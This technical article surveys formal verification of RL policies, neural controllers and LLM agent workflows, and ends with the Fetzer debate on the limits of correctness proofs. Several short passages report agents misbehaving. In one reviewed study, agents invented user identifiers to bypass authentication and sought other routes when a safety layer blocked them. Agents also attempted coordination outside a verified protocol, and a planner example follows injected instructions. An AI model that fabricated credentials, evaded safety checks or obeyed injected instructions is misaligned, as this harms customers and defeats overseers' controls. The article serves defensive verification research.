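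*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes COOL-MC, a tool that builds this chain starting from the initial state. It runs the policy there, adds the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats the process from those states. This leaves out the parts of the environment that the policy doesn't reach, which can save a lot of memory. Gross and Spieker (2024) extend the approach to policies that choose their actions at random in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

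The corridor robot shows what such a calculation involves. As before, each command to stop fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the robot rolling. Suppose a trained policy always rolls until it is two tiles from the wall. There it rolls on with probability 0.3 and orders a stop with probability 0.7, and on the last tile it always orders a stop. Once stopped, the robot stays where it is. It reaches the last tile still rolling if the policy rolls on or the first stop fails, and it hits the wall if the stop on the last tile then fails too:

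(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.00307.

The policy therefore crashes in about 0.3% of runs. An engineer who replaced the random choice with the more likely action, "stop", would calculate a crash probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is thirty times too low.

This method runs the actual network in every state, so it represents the policy exactly. It does simplify the environment, which must be finite and have a known probability for every outcome. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action. A robot whose brakes weaken with each use violates this last condition unless the modeller adds brake wear to the state.

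Real positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the continuous states into regions. The policy's probabilities vary within a region, so their model stores a range for each. If the probability of rolling on lies between 0.2 and 0.4 everywhere in the region around the second tile, the same calculation gives a crash probability between 0.21% and 0.41%. The true probability is guaranteed not to exceed the upper figure, but it may be lower than that for every real starting point. Smaller regions narrow the range but make the model larger.

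### Extracting a tree or an automaton

Another approach is to replace the network with something simpler. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) uses decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple checks such as "is the speed above 3?". Training a good tree directly is hard, and an earlier method failed even on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. The 2018 method therefore starts with a trained network, labels states with the action the network would take, and trains a tree on these examples. The tree achieved a perfect reward in each of the reported tests.

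A tree that gets a perfect reward can still act differently from the network it imitates. Suppose a trained network always stops the corridor robot two tiles from the wall. A program records the network's actions and produces a tree with a single test: roll if the distance is 3 or more, otherwise stop. The proof that the tree is safe takes one line and holds for a corridor of any length. But the robot never reached the last tile during the recording, so the examples don't show what the network does there. If someone puts the robot on that tile, the network might drive it into the wall, while the tree would keep it still. The engineer should install the tree, because the proof doesn't cover the network.

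A decision tree of this kind has no memory. If a policy depends on earlier inputs, the simpler model has to be an automaton, which moves between a small number of internal states. Suppose the robot's sensor reports "near" at a distance of 2 or less, and the policy stops the robot after two such reports in a row. The automaton for this policy has three states: no recent report, one report, and stopped. A model checker that allows the sensor to miss one report would find a crash. If the sensor misses the report at distance 2, the one at distance 1 counts as the first, and the robot rolls into the wall.

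L\*, the algorithm that Selvaraj and colleagues tried on lane-change software, can in principle learn such an automaton from a network. As with that software, nobody can compare the automaton with the network on every possible sequence of inputs, so tests could miss a difference that appears only after, say, twenty quiet steps.

### What closed-loop tools can handle in 2026

Most current closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of possible starting states. At each step, they calculate a set that contains every state the system could have reached. These sets are usually over-approximations, meaning they may include states the system can never enter. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that number of steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never be able to enter that unsafe state. The over-approximation can grow with every step,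 which makes long runs hard to verify.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition. Their own tool, CLIPPER, handles the network and the equations of motion together and divides the problem into smaller parts when its bounds are too loose. It solved 10 tasks, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. The table shows six of the tasks.

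| System | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER's time | Tools that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 5 of 6 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 3 of 6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 4 of 6 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 2 of 6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsolved | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsolved | none |

CLIPPER solved ten tasks, but four of them had false specifications, and for those four "solved" means only that the tool calculated the sets of reachable states. One of the four was an aircraft model with 12 state variables. The six systems that CLIPPER proved correct have only four or six state variables. The number of variables doesn't fully explain the results, since no tool solved spacecraft docking, which has four. All the results are for models that move in discrete time steps.

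The tools also now accept more kinds of network. Two older tools in the comparison require ReLU neurons, so they could not be used on seven of the tasks, while CLIPPER has no such restriction. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses smooth tanh neurons. It checks barrier functions, which mark out a region the system should never leave, and handles much larger networks than earlier methods based on general-purpose logic solvers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, attributes much of this kind of progress to graphics processors, which can calculate bounds for many parts of a problem at once.

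Proofs without a time limit remain harder. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues verified a network of 270 neurons, which they considered to be at the frontier for properties that cover a network's whole input range. They knew of no comparable work on unlimited time that used more than 30 neurons. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) proves a strong form of stability, that all the paths of a system converge, but demonstrates it on an inverted pendulum, which is a simple system.

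Analysing larger networks involves a choice between detail and speed. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), methods that describe every neuron need rapidly increasing time and memory as networks grow. Methods that summarise the whole network in a single number work at any depth, but they leave out how the network and the machine interact, so they can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. No method is likely to be fast on every system. As *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes, deciding whether a system is stable is NP-hard in general, even if its controller has only one neuron.

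Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem of network size, because it only has to run the network. The amount of computation it needs depends instead on the number of inputs. Their rounded states have five components, so halving every rounding step multiplies the number of cases by 32. A camera image gives a network such as TaxiNet thousands of inputs, far too many for this method. The text given to a large language model is no easier to divide into a manageable number of cases.

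## What can be modelled in agents built on large language models?

Researchers usually get around this problem by leaving the language model's internals out of the formal model. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses actions such as searching a database or sending an email, and ordinary code carries them out. That code often fixes a workflow, which sets the steps, which step can follow which, and where the language model has a choice. Researchers describe the workflow as a transition system and treat the language model as a component that may return any output within stated limits, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues let TaxiNet report any of the nine cells.

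Computer scientists call such a component an oracle. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines everything unpredictable into a single sequence of oracle responses, including language model outputs, random numbers, staff decisions, clock times and the order in which agents take their turns. If a property holds for every possible sequence, it holds whether the language model is good or bad. A company can therefore replace the model without repeating the proof, as long as the limits on the model's output stay the same.

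### A record read before authentication

Suppose a bank's support agent first uses a language model to classify each message as a general question, an account question or a complaint. For a general question, the agent goes straight to writing an answer. For an account question, ordinary code first authenticates the customer, and the agent reads the customer's record only if that succeeds. For a complaint, the developer forgot the authentication step and connected the branch directly to the step that reads the record.

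The bank requires that the agent never read a record before authentication. In temporal logic, this is

□(*read* ⇒ *authenticated*).

Here *read* is true whenever the agent is reading a record, and *authenticated* is false at the start and becomes true when authentication succeeds. A model checker finds a counterexample with three states:

| State | What happens | *authenticated* | *read* |
|---|---|---|---|
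| 1 | a message arrives | false | false |
| 2 | the language model returns "complaint" | false | false |
| 3 | the agent reads the customer's record | false | true: violation |

The model checker tries all three labels, so it finds the fault even if the language model hardly ever returns "complaint". Once the developer sends complaints through authentication too, the property holds whatever the label. Misclassified messages would still annoy customers, but they could not make the agent read a record early. The property does not cover the content of the answer, which might still include the wrong interest rate.

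Writing such models by hand takes time, so *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the workflow automatically from agents built with four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Developers write rules about the order of steps, and the tool turns each rule into a small automaton. For the authentication rule, the automaton only needs to record whether authentication has happened. The tool then searches all reachable combinations of workflow step and automaton state, which takes less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps.

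The tool also checks for human approval. The basic check passes if the workflow has a human step anywhere, even on a branch unrelated to the dangerous action. A stricter version deletes all human steps and searches again. If the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, it can do so without approval.

Dead ends are easier to find. In one example, a developer gives an email agent a new step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages, but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. The tool returns a trace that goes from start through classify, router and normal handler to draft response, where the agent gets stuck.

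Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had built themselves as test material. It found structural defects such as dead ends in 27% of them, and 55% broke a rule that required human approval. Because the workflows were built for testing, these percentages do not show how common such faults are in real products. Some counterexamples may also be spurious, because conditions in the code can rule out a path that the graph allows.

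AgentVerify (2026) likewise treats the language model as an oracle inside a finite-state machine. It has separate temporal-logic rules for memory, tool calls, added skills and the points where a human must be involved. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates AgentVerify's evaluation as one of 12 at high risk of bias. Typical weaknesses in that group are testing in a single domain, claiming effectiveness without numbers, and using a language model as judge with no correct answers to compare against.

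### Agents that wait for each other

When several agents work at once, a fault may depend on the order in which they act. Suppose one agent has locked a code repository and needs the build server, while another has locked the build server and needs the repository. Each waits for the other forever, which is a deadlock. If either had finished a moment earlier, the deadlock would not have occurred, so tests can easily miss it.

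*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this deadlock and many others in protocols written by a language model. Given a task in plain language, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels they can use to send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that a standard tool translates into a transition system. Wherever an agent must make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for changes, the code contains an "either/or" branch. The model checker, TLC, explores both options in every possible order of events. If it finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the protocol.

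In one task, seven agents had to produce a survey paper, and TLC found a trace of 97 steps that ended in a deadlock. The data analyst handled one request from each of the four researchers and then stopped. When the reviewer asked one researcher for changes, that researcher sent the analyst a second request and waited indefinitely for the figures. The reviewer was waiting for the researcher, and the editor-in-chief was waiting for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

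The benchmark has 48 tasks, and TLC eventually verified a protocol for every one. It verified 30 of them (62.5%) on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. No task needed more than four repairs, and deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In nine tasks, agents shared resources but sent no messages, and all nine passed on the first attempt. Xia and colleagues explain that language models reliably reproduce the standard remedy for deadlock, in which all agents take locks in the same order.

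TLC checks only cases in which the number of messages waiting in a channel stays within a limit, normally three. Five of the repairs followed searches that took too long, and they lowered this limit or simplified how agents retry. After such a repair, the proof is still valid but covers less behaviour. Xia and colleagues warn that simplifying a protocol can remove behaviour the task needs.

### From the verified protocol to the running agents

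Xia and colleagues apply a verified protocol by putting each agent's PlusCal steps into its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the protocol does not include, but it does not enforce the order of the steps.

An experiment with 270 runs on 15 tasks compared verified protocols with versions that had failed verification. With the failed versions, 31.1% of runs ended in a deadlock or a livelock (in which agents keep acting but make no progress), compared with 14.1% with the verified ones. The model checker TLC had ruled out deadlocks in the verified protocols, at least within its limits, but had not checked for livelocks. The remaining 14.1% must therefore come mostly from livelocks or from agents that did not follow the protocol.

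A larger experiment compared four ways of coordinating the agents on all 48 tasks, with 432 runs each. The agents used gpt-5-mini, a small language model.

| Coordination | Objectives met on average | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, no check against the protocol | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
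| Mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator is a program that carries out all coordination itself, so the agents cannot break the protocol. It had the fewest deadlocks, but more than half of its runs left something unfinished because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. The monitor gave the agents more freedom and got better results.

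The monitor also rejected 1,354 attempts to coordinate outside the protocol, about three per run. With a weaker language model, gpt-5-nano, it rejected 2,350. A formal model in which the language model returns only permitted outputs is therefore accurate only if ordinary code rejects all other outputs, since listing the permitted actions in the prompt does not reliably prevent others.

### Guarantees of progress

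Treating the language model as an oracle that may return anything works well for safety properties but badly for liveness properties. The property "the reviewer eventually approves the draft" fails because the reviewer may ask for changes forever. Xia and colleagues leave out liveness for this reason, and argue that a reviewer that keeps rejecting a draft may be doing its job properly. To guarantee progress, a modeller has to either assume something about the language model, as Dinh and Holvoet assumed that the drone's operator eventually gives permission, or have the code end the discussion after, say, five rounds.

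*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) presents two models. One describes a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. The other describes the life of a sub-task, from "created" through "in progress" to an end state such as "completed" or "error". The paper defines 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task, and many of these 30 properties are about progress. The models cover both MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a standard for connecting agents to each other, which earlier work had analysed separately.

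Some of the properties are about the order of steps. For every sub-task *i*, one of them requires

□(*i* starts ⇒ every sub-task that *i* depends on is complete).

In a financial planner, for example, this prevents one agent from investing the user's $1,000 before another has calculated the risk. Another property allows the host agent to call only agents and tools that have passed validation. Allegrini and colleagues assume that this validation works.

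They report no model-checking run and leave deriving such models from code to future work. A run might have exposed a conflict between their properties. Besides the rule about order, the properties require that every request eventually get a reply and that the host agent reply only after all sub-tasks have started. If the risk calculation fails permanently, the rule about order prevents the investment from ever starting, so the host agent must not reply, even though it is required to reply eventually. The host agent could resolve this by making a new plan without the investment, but none of the 30 properties requires it to.

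### Contracts for single steps

Instead of leaving the language model completely free, a modeller can state what each step needs and what it should produce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, do this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each step has a precondition and a postcondition, and the proofs rest on an explicit assumption called *LLMExec*:

if Π ⊨ *pre*, then there is a Π′ = LLM(*step*, Π) such that Π′ ⊨ *post*.

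Π stands for the facts established before the step, and Π′ for those established after it. The program checks that earlier steps establish everything later steps need. This check assumes only that the language model can produce a suitable result, not that it always will. A workflow that passes is therefore consistent, but any run may still fail.

The check finds faults that are easy to overlook. In one workflow, a step meant to verify a bug fix needed evidence from the step that had written the fix, but each step ran in a fresh conversation, so the evidence was missing. In another, the agent judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after another in the same conversation, so its view of the first could influence its view of the others. Many such faults concern the workflow as a whole. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about AI papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8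 failed when Wang and colleagues removed the rules about the whole workflow.

To test whether passing the check matters in practice, they had Claude Opus 4.6 generate workflows and picked three that passed and three that failed for each kind of task. Five other language models then ran these workflows on 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and on 100 questions about AI papers.

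| Task | Solved with workflows that passed | Solved with workflows that failed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 |
| Questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 |

The difference had the same sign for all five language models on both tasks. But with only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of it. Workflows that fail the check may also be carelessly designed in other ways. The workflows that passed still failed to solve about four in ten software problems.

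After a run, the library can check whether each step met its postcondition. It uses Lean where possible, and otherwise other programs or a language model as judge. In one software task, it traced a failure to the verification step, which had accepted a fix although some tests still failed. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite that step's instructions, and the next attempt succeeded.

### From plain language to logic

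A developer who wants to check a rule has to express it in logic first, and few developers can. Language models can translate rules, but they may change the meaning. Suppose the bank's rule is "read the record only after authentication", and a language model returns

□(*read* ⇒ ◇*authenticated*).

This is a valid formula, but an agent that reads the record and authenticates the customer a minute later satisfies it. A model checker would therefore return "true" for the behaviour the bank wants to prevent.

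Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck. Their review cites Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations kept the meaning. The best model with additional training reached 34.2%. For translation into temporal logic, the review reports figures from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the method resolves ambiguities.

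GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the language models of late 2026. They also concern planning problems, which are longer than most safety rules. But a formula with the wrong meaning still passes the same syntax checks as a correct one, so somebody who can read the formula has to compare it with the rule, or at least try it on a few traces that should violate it.

Xavier et al. and Xia et al. partly avoid the problem because they look for dead ends and deadlocks, which are faults in almost any workflow, so nobody has to translate a rule to find them. In TraceFix, however, a language model turns the task description into a protocol. If it misreads the description, TLC could verify a protocol that has no such faults but is for the wrong task. A language model that writes a formal model of existing code can make similar mistakes.

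### Is it worth verifying only the workflow?

The main objection is that the formal model leaves out the source of most of the danger. Allegrini and colleagues describe an attack on their financial planner in which a malicious agent inserts instructions that make the planner transfer money to the wrong account. The planner could follow these instructions while carrying out every sub-task in the right order and using only validated tools.

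One study in the review by Dantas and colleagues supports this objection. It tested agents that handle customer transactions. A safety layer stopped most of their unsafe actions, but the agents still completed few tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user identifiers to get past authentication and tried other routes when the safety layer blocked one. Proving that authentication always comes first is of little use if the authentication step accepts an invented identifier.

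Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study of two language models in one domain. They give seven of the nine main claims in their review the same rating, and give none the highest. The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and a later check by three of the authors found 11 relevant papers that were missing.

The review also reports a more encouraging result for Agent-C, a 2025 system that checks rules about the order of actions while the language model is writing a tool call. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call instead of just blocking a forbidden one. With it, GPT-5 followed the rules in all cases, up from 83.7%, and its task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Together with the mediator's poor completion rate in TraceFix, this suggests that the lack of an alternative, rather than the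 rules themselves, causes agents to fail.

The best argument for verifying the workflow is that ordinary code can enforce it. If the tool that reads records cannot run until authentication has succeeded, no output of the language model can change that, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. The checks are also quick, since TLC needed less than a minute for each verified protocol. A developer can also move some of the dangerous content into the workflow. For example, the code can compare the account number in a transfer with a list the customer has approved. The modeller can then prove that no money goes to an account outside the list, although the language model may still choose the wrong account from it.

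Agents are harder to model the more freedom they have. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents plan as they go, so there is no fixed workflow to check in advance. The model-checking studies they reviewed dealt with plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task can involve hundreds. Some agents also have a tool that runs any command the language model writes. A formal model could represent this as a single action, "run command", but that action would cover both listing the files in a folder and deleting them all.

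Verifying the workflow is clearly worth the effort for a bank's support agent with a few tools. A general coding agent's safety depends much more on which files, accounts and networks its commands can reach, so a useful formal model would have to describe those access limits instead of the order of the agent's steps.

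## How can an unsafe system be proved safe?

A model of an agent's workflow leaves out the language model's answers on purpose, but a model can also leave out a danger by accident. A theorem prover may then accept a correct proof that a controller is safe, even though the controller would crash on a real road. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) analyses two such errors. In the first, the modelled world adapts to the controller, so a car that never brakes counts as safe because every obstacle moves out of its way. In the second, the assumptions rule out every case in which the controller has to act.

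### A test that deletes traces

Both errors come from the way engineers write assumptions in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the ground-rover proof. The general model is

*init* → [(*env*; *aux*; *ctrl*; *plant*)∗] *guarantee*.

Four parts run one after another, and ∗ means that this loop can repeat any number of times.

- *env*, the environment, picks values for whatever lies outside the car, here the position of an obstacle.
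- *aux*, the auxiliary system, is the rest of the driving software, which requests an acceleration.
- *ctrl*, the safety controller, passes the request on or replaces it with braking.
- *plant*, the physical car, moves for up to *T* seconds.

*env* and *aux* each pick any number and then apply a test, written ?*P*. The run continues if *P* is true; otherwise the logic deletes it. This is a convenient way to write an assumption about obstacles, such as "pick any position, then delete the run unless the obstacle is far enough away". The square brackets mean that the guarantee holds after every run that remains. A deleted run cannot violate the guarantee, so every test makes the proof easier.

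### The obstacle that moves away

Suppose the car is at position *x* with speed *v*, and the obstacle is at *c*. The guarantee is *x* ≤ *c*. The environment's test is *c* − *x* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), which keeps the obstacle outside the car's braking distance. The model needs an assumption like this because no controller can stop a moving car for an obstacle that appears right in front of it.

The faulty controller accepts a request whenever full acceleration *a* would not carry the car past the obstacle before the next check:

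*c* − *x* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2.

Otherwise it brakes harder than *b*. It never asks whether the car could still stop afterwards.

Selvaraj and colleagues show the consequence with *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *T* = 1 (in metres and seconds). The car is stationary at 0, the obstacle is at 1, and the software requests an acceleration of 1.8. Full acceleration would take the car exactly 1 metre, so the controller accepts the request. A second later the car is at 0.9 metres and moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1. To avoid the obstacle, it would have to brake at about 16 m/s², twice the limit in the highway model.

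On a road, the car would hit the obstacle. In the model, *env* now picks a new position, and the test deletes every run in which the obstacle is less than 1.44 metres away, so the obstacle has to jump at least 44 centimetres. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore proves that the car never passes an obstacle, using the invariant *x* ≤ *c*. Each cycle starts with an obstacle at a sufficient distance, and during that cycle the car either cannot reach it or brakes hard enough to stop. If the car ends the cycle too close to the obstacle, the next cycle's test deletes every run in which the obstacle has not moved far enough away.

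To block such a proof, the modeller first lists the moves that the environment must always be free to make, as a relation *R*(*e*, *e*′) between its old and new values. For the obstacle, *R* is *c* ≤ *c*′, so it may stay where it is or move away. If *J* is the invariant and *s* the state of the car, the first theorem requires, for all *s*, *e* and *e*′,

*J*(*s*, *e*) ∧ *R*(*e*, *e*′) → ⟨*env*⟩(*e* = *e*′).

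The angle brackets mean that at least one run does this. The condition therefore requires that the environment can make every listed move wherever the invariant holds. If this condition holds and each cycle preserves the invariant, the controller preserves it for every listed move, and this result does not depend on deleting runs.

The invariant *x* ≤ *c* fails this condition. It holds when the car is at 0.9 metres, moving at 1.8 m/s towards an obstacle at 1 metre, yet the test does not allow the obstacle to stay there. A stronger invariant, *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*c* − *x*), means that the car can still stop. It meets the condition, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, because after the first second *v*² is 3.24 and the right-hand side is only 0.6. The false proof no longer works with either invariant.

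The repaired controller includes the braking distance from the higher speed, (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*), in the distance it requires. This gives the same formula as for the car with a delayed decision in the first hybrid model above. In the example, the controller requires 1.67 metres, so it refuses the request and the car does not move.

A simpler remedy, and good modelling practice, is to give the environment a default option of doing nothing. This would have exposed the fault. The theorem is more general because the modeller can list other moves too, but it does not protect against a move the modeller forgets.

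### A controller with nothing to do

The second faulty model keeps the same controller and adds one assumption about the rest of the software. In each cycle, *aux* requests only accelerations that move the car no further than its braking distance. The environment already keeps the obstacle outside that distance, so the car cannot reach it within the cycle, whatever the controller does. At 12 m/s, for example, the braking distance is 24 metres and the car covers at most 13 metres in a second.

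KeYmaera X again proves the guarantee. It also proves it with the controller removed:

*J* → [*env*; *aux*; *plant*] *J*, with *J* being *x* ≤ *c*.

The proof therefore gives no information about the controller. Working through the new assumption by hand also shows that the car never moves. The model starts with the car at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so *aux* can never request forward acceleration.

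The second theorem gives a condition under which the controller does matter. Its invariant *J*(*s*, *e*, *u*) also includes an action *u*, and means that the car could still stop after applying *u* for one period. With *u*₁ as a fixed reference action, here braking at *b*, the condition is that there are *s*, *e* and *u*₁ such that

*J*(*s*, *e*, *u*₁) ∧ ⟨*env*; *aux*⟩(¬*J*(*s*, *e*, *u*) ∧ ⟨*plant*⟩¬*J*(*s*, *e*, *u*₁)).

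In words, the car can stop at first, but the environment and the other software can then choose an action that would make stopping impossible, and the physics does not correct this. The stationary car one metre from the obstacle is an example. If the controller let the request for 1.8 m/s² through, the car could no longer stop in time, so the controller has to intervene.

The table shows how the checks separate the faulty models from the corrected one.

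| Model | Invariant | Extra condition | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle moves away | *x* ≤ *c* | none | yes, wrongly |
| Obstacle moves away | *x* ≤ *c* | environment free to make listed moves | no |
| Obstacle moves away | *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*c* − *x*) | environment free to make listed moves | no |
| Controller has nothing to do | *x* ≤ *c* | none | yes, wrongly |
| Controller has nothing to do | *x* ≤ *c* | controller must matter | no |
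| Corrected | *x* ≤ *c* | none | yes |
| Corrected | *x* ≤ *c* | both | no |
| Corrected | *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*c* − *x*) | both | yes |

A check can fail even when the controller is sound, as in the second-to-last row, where the invariant is too weak. The stronger invariant describes the largest set of states from which braking at *b* can keep the car safe. Control engineers have formulas for such sets in simple systems, so a modeller can sometimes look the invariant up.

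The article extends *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), a conference paper by the same four researchers. One addition is a test of both checks on somebody else's model, taken from an existing proof about the European Train Control System. The model passed both, which is mild evidence that the checks work beyond the running example. This result is unsurprising, since the model's creators had built their invariant around whether the train can still be controlled.

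The first error also occurs when a program automatically constructs a controller from a requirement of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantee". The program can satisfy this requirement with a controller that forces the environment to break those assumptions. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a 2014 review that found no complete solution to this problem.

### Vacuous proofs

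A proof is vacuous if it succeeds only because the model excludes the cases in which the specification could fail. This can happen because "if *A*, then *G*" is true whenever *A* is false. In the extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, so no run passes the tests and every controller counts as "safe".

A less obvious case is the corridor robot with the wrong braking threshold, which rolls onto the last tile and hits the wall. Suppose a modeller adds the assumption that the robot is never rolling on the last tile, perhaps because nobody has seen it happen. This removes the state (1,1) and every trace through it from the model, so the model checker returns "true" for a controller that crashes.

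Engineers can look for contradictory assumptions by proving that at least one run passes all the tests. The car whose controller has nothing to do meets this requirement, because staying parked counts as a run. For a more demanding check, engineers can break the model on purpose, for example by removing the controller or making it always accelerate. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the controller.

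### Too many traces or too few

A model can differ from the real system in two directions, with opposite effects on what a result is worth.

| | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in the model | every real trace, possibly others | only real traces, possibly not all |
| No violation found | the real system is safe | a missing trace may still be unsafe |
| Counterexample found | may be a false alarm | a real fault |

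Suppose the corridor robot sometimes slides one tile after a stop command if the floor is wet. A model in which any stop may end in a slide covers both wet and dry floors. Checking it finds a crash, which is a false alarm in a building whose floors are always dry. A model in which the robot always stops at once is an under-approximation for the wet floor, so a proof of □(*d* ≥ 1) in that model does not hold there.

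In these terms, the first faulty car model lacks the traces in which an obstacle stays still, as most obstacles do. Many models both add behaviour that the real system lacks and omit behaviour that it has, like the highway model with its aggressive traffic and perfect sensors. König and colleagues were therefore right to be cautious about proofs. The rounded ACAS Xu system is neither kind of approximation, because rounding can change the advice.

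Over-approximating everything would be safest, but then hardly any proof would succeed. The engineer therefore has to exclude some possibilities, and the proof does not show whether they will occur in the real world.

### The moonrise of 1960

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether this last gap limits verification or defeats it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, begins with an incident on 5 October 1960. The American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack, but its radar had detected the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

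Smith argued that a program works with a model of the world, and that every model must leave things out to be useful. The program's actions, however, take place in the whole world. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model, so if the model leaves out the moon, the proof does too. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" between two descriptions instead of "correctness".

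The specification can be wrong too. Smith imagines a program that must split a number *C* into factors, with the specification *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, so the proof is valid, but the program is useless because the programmer forgot to exclude 1. Simulation does not solve this problem, since a simulator is also built on a model. Smith accepts that attempting a proof is worthwhile, because it forces people to spell out the model and often uncovers mistakes.

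Smith sees no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. Whether it would have depends on whether the model over-approximated or under-approximated the environment. If the modellers had allowed strong radar echoes at any time, with or without missiles, a tool would quickly have returned a trace with an echo, an alarm and no attack, even if nobody had thought of the moon. But the modellers might well have then ruled out that trace by assuming that only missiles produce such echoes.

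### Fetzer and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but that a program running on a machine is part of a causal process, and people can learn how such a process behaves only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing partly against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in a given environment.

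In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a goal that nobody held. They wrote that verification researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs and had applied those proofs to compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as to abstract programs. Fetzer replied that they had missed his distinction between absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, and relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

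More careful replies accepted part of his premise. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports one from Bevier, Smith and Young, who treated verification as a physical science that aims at accurate predictions. An electronic AND gate does not always behave like the Boolean function, but the difference is small enough to ignore. Dobson and Randell replied that a proof rules out certain kinds of error and so gives evidence that a program will run correctly. They also thought that advocates of verification had oversold it.

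Barwise, a logician, traced much of the quarrel to a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. All applied mathematics depends on the fit between the two, and in his view computers fit their models unusually well. More importantly for autonomous systems, he argued that a correct program can still be part of an incorrect system. Proving that the whole system does its job also requires a model of its users and surroundings, which he considered much harder to produce than a model of the computer or the solar system.

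In *Fetzer*, a much later reply on a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) notes that verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but the proof is vacuous and gives no assurance that a car is safe to ride in.

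Experience since then supports the moderate replies. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked a developer of seL4, an operating system kernel with proofs for all its functions, what the team still tests. The list includes code assumed correct in the proof, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the interface is what people wanted. Paulson adds that when researchers tested CompCert, a largely verified compiler, they found bugs only in its unverified parts.

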